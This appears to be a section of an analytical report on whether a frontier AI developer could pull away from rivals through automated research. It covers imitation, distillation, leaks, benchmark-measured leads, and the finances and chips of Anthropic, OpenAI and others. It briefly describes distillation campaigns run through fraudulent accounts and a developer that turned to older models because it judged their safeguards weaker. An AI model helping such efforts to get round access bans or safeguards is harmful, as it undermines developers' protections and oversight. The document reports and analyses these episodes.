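Conversation is harder to control. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, asked whether engineers would reveal their employer's know-how to people at competing firms. In at least one industry the answer was "quite uniformly yes", and he thought the same was probably true in many others. Engineers with similar interests met at conferences and elsewhere, got to know one another and began to trade information. Each side presumably expected something useful in return, so an engineer could see the trade as good for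 the employer too.

Several frontier developers have offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, where their staff can easily meet. Epoch AI suggests that this helps the rich developers there more than companies elsewhere. Conversations between staff may therefore keep the top American developers close in capability while doing little for a competitor in China.

A developer has no reason to let its automated researchers discuss their work with another company's. But the people who still work there can reveal that something worked, even if they know few details, and this may be enough to make competitors look for it.

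### Imitation once something works

A company may hesitate to spend $100 million on a method that might not work. It will hesitate much less once a competitor has shown that the method works, even if the competitor explains nothing. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many people thought impossible until Roger Bannister ran it in 1954.

In one well-documented case, a small academic team reproduced most of the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing fairly little about how it was made. The team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. They knew the general outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact architecture or the training techniques, which DeepMind published only on the day RoseTTAFold appeared. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on one standard measure of accuracy, compared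 with about 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half the computing power.

Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. DeepSeek trained its model, R1, with perhaps a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

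That rumour could be true even if, as nostalgebraist suggests, Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year late. A company might get the basic technique working in two weeks and then need a year to build the training tasks and infrastructure that make the most of it.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a repeating cycle. One developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and then the others identify the important advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models. Competitors normally start this work once there is a product to examine. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, so competitors had no product to study for seven months. A developer that never released its best model could make them wait indefinitely, unless someone who knew how it worked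 told them.

Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for a large shortage of chips. Its analysis concerns "compute-poor" developers, which have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even if a compute-poor developer understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own, during which the leader would move further ahead. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so even with copying they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works.

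Some methods also help small developers less. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, a transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design, the LSTM, when both were tiny, and 26 times less when the computing budget was 30 times as large. The experiments were far smaller than a modern training run, but if the pattern holds, a follower with less computing power than the leader would benefit less from the same method, even if it copied the method exactly.

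These points matter much less for a rival that has as many chips as the leader. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not need to overcome a tenfold shortage of chips to catch one another, and they have enough chips to test many guesses about what a competitor did. Epoch AI's doubts are therefore weak evidence that one of these three could pull far ahead of the other two.

### What distillation can copy

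Distillation lets a rival copy directly from the leader's model by training its own model on the answers the leader's model gives. The most useful material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a weaker model can learn to imitate the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion.

Distillation can save a great deal of computing power, but only after someone has paid to train the original model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, and took only 3 percent of the computing power used to train BERT.

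Distillation probably saves less computing for modern general-purpose models. Epoch AI looked at Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one of the methods behind Olmo 3, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another clue is that people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but probably not close it.

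The student also has to be large enough. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the best of them did nearly as well as R1, but the smallest did much worse on some tests:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
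| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but lost about half or more on the other two tests. A distilled model can therefore look closer to the leader's model than it is, especially if its developer chose training questions that resemble the benchmarks.

Distillation mostly copies results. The student's developer gets good answers but does not learn how the leader built the model that gave them, and it has to distill again when the leader's next model appears. To go beyond imitation, it also needs its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score.

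### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

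Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, or small pieces of text, from 10 million exchanges. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 used only about 4 billion tokens.

In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes this reply and reports that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless", objected to the lack of evidence, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

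In September, Anthropic made more detailed accusations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot accounted for over 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek for 12.1 million in 14 days of July. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training.

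China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless on 9 September. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

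Xian's reply reasonably answers the claim about Fable, because two weeks is very little time to collect data and train on it. But it doesn't answer the claim in Anthropic's September report that Moonshot had been harvesting the older Opus models. The copyright point is about whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened or helped.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has an interest in showing that their progress depends on Claude. But it also has detailed logs, and a second American developer has now complained about Moonshot, so large-scale distillation probably took place. How much the Chinese models gained is much less clear, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved.

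Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure and advance its research on model architecture, and that SenseTime used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. This may be the most important allegation for the escape argument, although it isn't strictly about distillation. If it is true, these developers were using the leader's model as an automated researcher, despite a ban on access from their country. Such use helps a rival do its own research, so it can advance beyond the level of the model it borrowed.

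Distillation depends on access to the leader's model. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public. It also says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and gave up because Fable's safeguards got in the way. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

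Withholding a model therefore seems to keep rivals from distilling it, but this may not help the leader much if another developer sells a model that is nearly as good. Rivals can distill that model instead and lose little. The further the withheld model is ahead of the best public one, the less distillation helps them.

### Leaks and theft

Rivals can steal what the leader refuses to sell. In a review of trade secrets, the UK government lists reverse engineering and theft among their weaknesses and describes cybertheft and economic espionage as increasing concerns. It also notes that most trade secrets are not highly valuable, but the weights of an unreleased automated researcher obviously would be.

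Anthropic's September report also describes a group that used AI at every stage of its operations and that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. After several days of reverse engineering, it had the product's architecture, a list of its components and details of an unannounced product. The firms Mansfield studied usually kept such details from their rivals for about a year. This is a single case from a different industry, and someone who knows how a drone works may still be unable to manufacture it, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can use them as soon as they have enough chips and suitable software.

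Automating research could make each theft more damaging. When people do the research, a thief who copies the company's files misses what the staff know but never wrote down. Automated researchers work in text and code, so a company may have a searchable record of every experiment they ran, including the failures. A rival that stole this record would learn the results and much of how the company reached them.

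### Fewer people to leak, better tools to copy

The leader might replace most of its researchers with AI, which would leave fewer people who could give its secrets away. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of passing it to a rival in any month. If 1,000 people know the secret, there is a 63 percent chance that it gets out within a month. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5 percent, and the secret lasts about 20 months on average instead of less than two. Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for expecting less espionage.

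The example understates how much rivals could learn, because the 50 people would probably be senior staff who understand the whole programme. Competitors would try harder to hire them, and any one of them could reveal more than most of the original 1,000.

Rivals' own AI tools also improve, and could study a new product, suggest how the leader built it and write the code to test each suggestion. They could also start from a rumour. But rivals would still need chips to run the tests, and if their AI is much worse than the leader's, it may suggest the wrong methods.

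Suppose a rival needs nine months to copy an advance. It spends three months hearing about the advance and hiring someone who understands it, then six months doing the research to reproduce it. Automation then makes research ten times as fast at both companies, but people still take three months to talk and change jobs. Copying now takes only 3.6 months, but in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 36 months at the old pace, up from nine. If AI also made hearing about the advance and hiring ten times as fast, copying would take 0.9 months, and the leader would again make only nine months of progress at the old pace.

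The leader can close most of the faster channels. AI can speed up distillation and the reverse engineering of products, but both normally require access to something the leader has released. Job moves and conversation still spread knowledge when the leader doesn't release its models, but only as fast as people change jobs and talk. Theft can be fast and hard to prevent, so computer security could matter more to the size of a lead than any employment contract.

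Rivals can also rediscover the leader's methods on their own, and their AI would speed this up. A rival with similar chips and AI only slightly worse than the leader's might rediscover them fast enough to keep the lead short, even if no secrets get out. A rival with a tenth of the chips is in a much worse position. Epoch AI expects that frontier developers could widen their lead over such rivals because they can run more of the best AI on their own research, even if the difference in computing power stays the same.

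## How long leads have lasted so far

Rivals have been catching up with leading AI models for several years, so we can measure how long it has taken. Most measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, but a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it.

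The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so one point is a little under four weeks of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model could complete in METR's tests.

### Looking forward and looking back

There are two ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the level of today's best model, and the backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level.

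scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked out both for China in July 2026, just after Moonshot released Kimi K3. K3's provisional score fell between those of two OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, so the backward-looking gap was 4.4 to 5.3 months. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, and estimated its score at 161. The trend for Chinese models reaches 161 in March 2027, which makes that gap 11 months.

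The escape argument is about the forward-looking gap, because a time lead is how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's current level. This gap equals the backward-looking one if both developers follow the same path, but it is longer when the leader is pulling away. In the earlier invented example of two developers at 314 and 143, the leader had passed 143 about eight months before, but the rival needed another 27 months to reach 314. The backward-looking gap can therefore make an escaping leader look much closer to its rival than it is. Until the follower catches up, however, it is the only gap that anyone can measure without a forecast.

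### Leading models and leading companies

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median for the 17 models that led after GPT-4 was about seven weeks. Epoch AI published these figures in July 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two compatible explanations: GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, and competition has become much fiercer.

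The Decoder also writes that the lead changed hands 17 times, but that figure counts changes between models, and OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times between GPT-4's release and June 2026. OpenAI held it for 200 days from September 2024, for 216 days from April 2025 and for 180 days from December 2025. Anthropic and Google had shorter leads of 16 to 84 days, before Anthropic took the lead again in June 2026. So a company has often led for about half a year, even though each of its models led for only a few weeks.

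Many of these changes at the top are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if it raises the top score by any amount, and it recalculates old scores as new benchmarks come in. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in its July figures, but Fable 5 was ahead by 0.8 in September. Each score has a margin of error of about three points either way.

With that caution, the same scores show how long some models led before another company matched them. The lead lasted 126 days for GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, 96 days for GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, and 47 days for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April. Anthropic was the company that caught up each time. It matched the March and April models on the same day, with Fable 5, so the later model was bound to have the shorter lead. The drop from 96 to 47 days is therefore weak evidence that leads are shrinking. The 126-day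 figure also depends on a narrow miss. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored a tenth of a point below GPT-5.2 Pro, and would otherwise have matched it after 56 days.

### Open models and Chinese models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are another group of followers. In October 2025, Epoch AI found them three months behind the best models on average, or about seven points. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, lists the lag since January 2026 as four months, or eight points.

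At 14 points a year, eight points is nearly seven months of progress, not four. The two figures probably differ because models improve in jumps, so a follower can match a fairly recent model while the newest one is well ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, by the firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 was already at 60.

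Chinese developers make most of the strongest open models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open or not, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time was American.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, think that followers are catching up faster. They divide recent AI into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each period. By their count, that time has halved with each period. In the reasoning period, an open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

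The halving of the lag depends on starting the agent period with Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time and did better on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and open models took six months to match it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the lag would have fallen by less than a third. With only three periods, one unusual model could create or erase the trend. Each month of lag also represents more progress than it used to, because the frontier has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models appeared.

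*How far behind are open models?* finds nearly the opposite. It uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to reach each score that a closed model had reached first. Open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Both gaps were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

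The difference between public and private test results suggests that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks, or train on some of the questions by accident. But the private tests may overstate how far open models lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests.

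The measured lag can depend more on the choice of test than on the model. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on Epoch AI's. On FrontierMath it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In October 2026, Epoch AI found the best open model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. A true lag of six months or more seems more likely than one of three months, and there is no clear evidence that it is shrinking.

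This evidence is a weak test of the escape argument, because the followers have far fewer chips than the leaders and would be behind even without automated research. The better test is whether one well-funded developer pulls away from the others.

### The leading developers in 2026

The table gives the score of each developer's best released model at five dates, from Epoch AI's September data. Chinese developers share a column.

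| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Best Chinese model | Gap between first and second company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 133.1 | 7.5 |
| Mid-2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 | 145.8 | 142.0 | 1.7 |
| End of 2025 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 146.5 | 2.0 |
| Mid-2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 154.6 | 153.6 | 0.8 |
| 13 August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 157.3 | 0.8 |

OpenAI and Anthropic stayed close together through the autumn releases. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index.

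Other tests give conflicting results about which of the two is better. Fable 5.2 came first on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a SemiAnalysis benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls Astra bad at software engineering, Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated.

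Google's position changed the most. It had the best model in the world for three weeks in late 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it was eight points behind. Part of that drop came from its release schedule, since its best model in June had come out in February. It had recovered some ground by August, even before Gemini 4.

### Did automation widen the gaps?

AI did much more of the research at frontier developers in 2026 than in 2025, but the gap between the top two developers' released models did not grow. It should have grown if automated research let one company pull away from its competitors. The gap was two points at the end of 2025, less than one in the middle of 2026 and about two again in the autumn. The leaders did pull ahead of Google for a while, but the best Chinese model was closer to the frontier in August than at the start of the year.

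The evidence of a real speed-up is strongest for Anthropic, which gained 12.5 points in the first half of 2026 while OpenAI gained 6.6. But Anthropic began the year five points behind, so its faster progress closed a gap. A developer that is pulling ahead from second place looks the same as one that is only catching up until it draws level. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year and OpenAI by 14. At those rates, Anthropic would have been about five points ahead by early November, but the two were roughly level.

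One explanation is that automated research has had only a small effect so far. If one developer alone works 1.7 times as fast as before for six months, it makes 4.2 extra months of progress, or about five points, which is larger than the usual error in a score and would probably show. If it works only 1.2 times as fast, it gains 1.4 points, which nobody could distinguish from noise. The scores are therefore evidence against one company having a large advantage, but they don't rule out a small one.

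Alternatively, OpenAI and Anthropic may have automated their research at about the same time, cancelling each other's advantage. This is plausible because both use agents heavily. But if both had sped up a great deal, the frontier should have risen faster than before, and there is little sign that it did. Epoch AI's straight-line trend, fitted to models up to June 2026, reaches 166 in late September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at around that time. A moderate acceleration could still have gone undetected, since Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a new leading model in early December runs from 165 to 175.

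The third possibility is that the leader keeps its best models in-house, where no public index can include them, as happened in early 2026. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, when the best public model scored 156. If that version was as good as the one Anthropic announced in April, it was up to five points better than any public model, and none matched it until GPT-5.5 Pro came out 58 days later. Epoch AI's index shows OpenAI in the lead for that whole period. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) pointed out at the time that only Anthropic's engineers could use the company's best model for general work, and predicted that this kind of advantage would become more important.

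OpenAI probably had GPT-5.5 in-house for part of those 58 days, so Anthropic's real lead may have been much smaller. A hidden lead should eventually become visible, but Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's best model when Anthropic released it to the public in June. Either the head start from Mythos Preview had not grown, or Anthropic by then had a better model that it did not release. Long delays between training and release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable, roughly half the delay for GPT-4.

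Finally, benchmarks may hide real differences. Fable 5.1 scored 167 on Epoch AI's software engineering benchmarks and GPT-6 Astra scored 164, but Astra was well ahead in mathematics. Much of AI research is programming, so Anthropic could have the better automated researcher even if the general index shows it level or slightly behind. Differences can be much larger on tasks that few models can do. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, three Claude models passed between 9 and 11 percent of attempts, compared with 4.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 3.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

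Developers also report some of the benchmark scores themselves and can choose which ones to publish. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The most likely explanation is that AI gives OpenAI and Anthropic similar, fairly modest advantages. Only one of them could have a big advantage that hasn't shown up in its released models or the benchmarks for most of a year, but that would require more coincidences.

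The growing lead of OpenAI and Anthropic over some competitors is weak evidence that automating AI research lets a developer escape competition. Second Thoughts notes that both companies were outperforming the rest of the industry for several years before AI tools were good enough to matter much. Their early success brought them investment, customers and talented staff, which would have kept helping them in 2026 even without automation.

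### What to look for next

Larger speed-ups would make the test much easier. If one developer began working four times as fast while its closest rival's pace stayed the same, it would gain three extra months of progress, or 3.5 points, every month. Its lead would grow by more than ten points in a quarter. If a company credibly reports a speed-up of that size and its rivals are still within two or three points of it six months later, competitive smoothing will have passed a serious test. The comparison would have to include the company's unreleased models, since they could account for most of its lead.

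The clearest sign that a leader is escaping competition would be the second company taking longer to match each new model, perhaps three months for one, five for the next and eight for the one after. This growing gap should also appear on private benchmarks and in software engineering, and it should be measured from the date the leader's own staff first use each model. Outsiders rarely know that date, but developers could publish it afterwards without revealing anything about how the model works.

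A growing gap in points would not be enough to show that automated research is extending one developer's lead, because the gap also grows when every developer speeds up together, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. A single release that is far ahead would not be enough either, since GPT-4 had the longest lead of any model, and that was before automated research could have contributed much.

scaling01's forecast for China provides one test with a date attached. It has Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 between late December 2026 and mid-June 2027, and the best of them was at 157 in August. If they get there early, catching up is faster than the trend implied. If they are still short of 161 in the summer of 2027, the leaders' automated research might be the reason, but so might a shortage of chips or better protection against distillation.

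## Whether the market still limits the leader

The fourth premise of the escape argument is that the market does not force the leader to share. A developer would get the largest head start by keeping its automated researchers to itself, but someone has to pay for the chips they run on, and so far most of that money has come from customers. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Serving customers also uses computing power that could otherwise run experiments.

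### What selling earns

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of that year, most of it on research and development. Less than a third is estimated to have gone on serving customers.

If all the remaining computing went to research, turning customers away would have given researchers at most 50% more chips. It would also have cost Anthropic its revenue, which was $16.3 billion for the same six months, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Each dollar spent on computing for customers brought in at least about $5.50. The company's operating loss for the half-year was $0.7 billion, so customers were paying for nearly all of its research.

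As long as chips are for sale, a developer gets more research computing by selling than by hoarding. A chip shortage weakens this argument, but only a severe one would overturn it. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Even if chips cost twice as much at short notice, $5.50 would rent nearly three times the computing that earned it.

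But the leader does not have to sell its best model. Customers choose among the products on offer, so it only needs to sell one that beats its closest rival's. In the earlier invented example, the first developer's internal system reached 314 when its rival's best was 143. It could sell a model that scores 150, keep most of its customers, and use the 314 system for research. It would lose only the extra revenue the better model would have brought in. As the lead grows, competition therefore forces the leader to release a smaller share of its capability.

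Holding back is expensive when a rival is close behind. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has to pay for the computing it ordered, while its customers can leave at any time. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. One quarter is weak evidence, and demand may also dip in summer. Still, when OpenAI and Anthropic are within a point or two of each other, either would take a real risk by keeping its best model in-house for half a year.

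### How long a developer could stop selling

Suppose Anthropic stopped selling anyway. On 30 September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. It then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its IPO, for $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). A private sale at the same time brought the total raised to about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Added to the $146.6 billion, that makes about $266 billion.

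Anthropic also owes large compute payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, and Anthropic pays the remainder in equal monthly amounts, the $266 billion would last 32 months. Including its other costs, which ran at about $8 billion per half-year in early 2026, shortens that to 28 months.

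This is a rough estimate. Some of the other costs are paid in shares rather than cash, and the computing bills probably rise over time, so the money might last longer. Anthropic may also be able to get out of some contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that allow termination. On the other hand, the 28-month estimate assumes that Anthropic buys nothing beyond what it has already ordered.

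OpenAI depended much more on investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Investors were in effect covering about 60 percent of its costs. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). With no revenue, that would pay for 3.6 years at the 2025 level of spending, or less than two years if its costs have since doubled.

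Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a leading project could live off money from investors, a parent company or a government for "five years or so". He said that AI companies regularly go years without a profit, and gave the example of DeepMind, which was then losing its parent company about $1 billion a year. He thought that if progress became ten or a hundred times faster, investors would not become ten or a hundred times more impatient.

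The sums are now far larger than the ones he had in mind. Anthropic's computing bill for the coming year is about 70 times DeepMind's old annual loss, and few investors could pay that much every year for five years. But a leader whose research goes four times as fast as before doesn't need five years, because in 28 months it would make more than nine years of progress at the old pace. Google could probably keep up such spending the longest, because it has a very profitable business outside AI.

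Kokotajlo also predicted that leading companies would "go quiet" early in the transition, after receiving huge investments or being nationalised. By late 2026 the investments had arrived, and Second Thoughts observes that leading American developers now rarely publish their methods. But they were still selling their products. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualised revenue at $80 billion in October, up from $65 billion in July.

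A company that stopped selling would also send its customers to its rivals. If OpenAI picked up half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, it would gain about $34 billion a year, as much as it spent in all of 2025. But OpenAI would need chips to serve those customers, and in a shortage it might have to take them from its own researchers. A leader's withdrawal could therefore slow its rivals' research for a few months, though over a year or two the added revenue would pay for more research.

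### Money for the second-placed company

A developer that falls behind can still raise money if investors think it might catch up. Investors have given large sums to several rivals at once. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, two months after OpenAI raised $122 billion. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised a record $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic's IPO later broke that record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

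Investors also value the top two companies similarly. The November share sale implied a value of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, while OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion. These figures fit a lasting rivalry and a winner-takes-all contest equally well, and in either case the second company can raise money. If investors were certain that one of the two would take the whole market and the other would end up worthless, they would value each company in proportion to its chance of winning, and these valuations would imply odds of about 55 to 45.

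Anthropic's shareholders have little power to push it to sell its best model, even if they want the revenue sooner. Mowshowitz notes that the founders hold a special class of share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely. The market instead influences Anthropic through its customers and the terms on which it can raise more money.

### Who has the chips

Money helps a rival only if it can turn the money into computing power. Developers seldom say how many chips they have, so contracts and bills have to stand in for a direct count:

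| Developer | Evidence on its computing power |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A computing bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and commitments of $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, mostly for computing |
| OpenAI | Payments to Microsoft of close to half its $34 billion costs in 2025; by one estimate from the first half of 2026, twice as much future capacity under contract as Anthropic |
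| Google | Almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined in the first half of 2026, though Google also rents chips to others |
| xAI | Two very large data centres, one of which it handed over to Anthropic |

The figures for OpenAI's contracts and Google's chips come from Second Thoughts, and Anthropic has signed large contracts since then. The figures are not enough to rank the companies, but they suggest that Anthropic, where the evidence of a research speed-up is strongest, did not have the most chips. A lasting advantage in chips could make a time lead grow, but here the followers may have that advantage.

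OpenAI could then overtake Anthropic even if it automated its research a few months later, as in the earlier example of a follower with more chips. With twice the chips, OpenAI would probably progress less than twice as fast as Anthropic, especially while people still do part of the work, but even a smaller speed advantage would eventually let it catch up and pass.

Anthropic has committed to spend an average of $5.9 billion a month on computing in the year to September 2027, about four times what it spent a month in early 2026. But Second Thoughts reports that the world's installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or more than triples in a year. If prices stayed the same, Anthropic's share of that capacity would rise only slightly.

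In Forethought's scenario, a leader buys up most of the world's chips. Capacity grows so quickly that a buyer can gain a large share without taking chips from current owners. A developer that starts with a fifth of the world's AI chips and buys half of all new ones for a year would end up with about two-fifths. But it would have to outbid every other developer and the cloud companies throughout that year, and they have signed many of their contracts years ahead.

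Chip and cloud companies usually prefer to have several customers, and even direct rivals sell computing power to one another. According to Rijo, Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion. It also rents from SpaceX under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Other companies own nearly everything Anthropic's models run on. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

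These arrangements spread the gains from any one developer's success. If automated researchers made Anthropic far more profitable, Google and SpaceX would collect part of the profit as rent and could spend it on their own models. The suppliers can also end their contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that if SpaceX gives notice as early as the contracts allow, Anthropic would lose the first block of computing by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. A supplier that competes with Anthropic might well want its chips back if it saw Anthropic's lead growing. Google's long-term contracts would be harder to end, and Google may be content to profit from whichever developer wins.

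A leader might also try to protect its position through regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have warned of government intervention that mainly protects incumbent firms and their profits.

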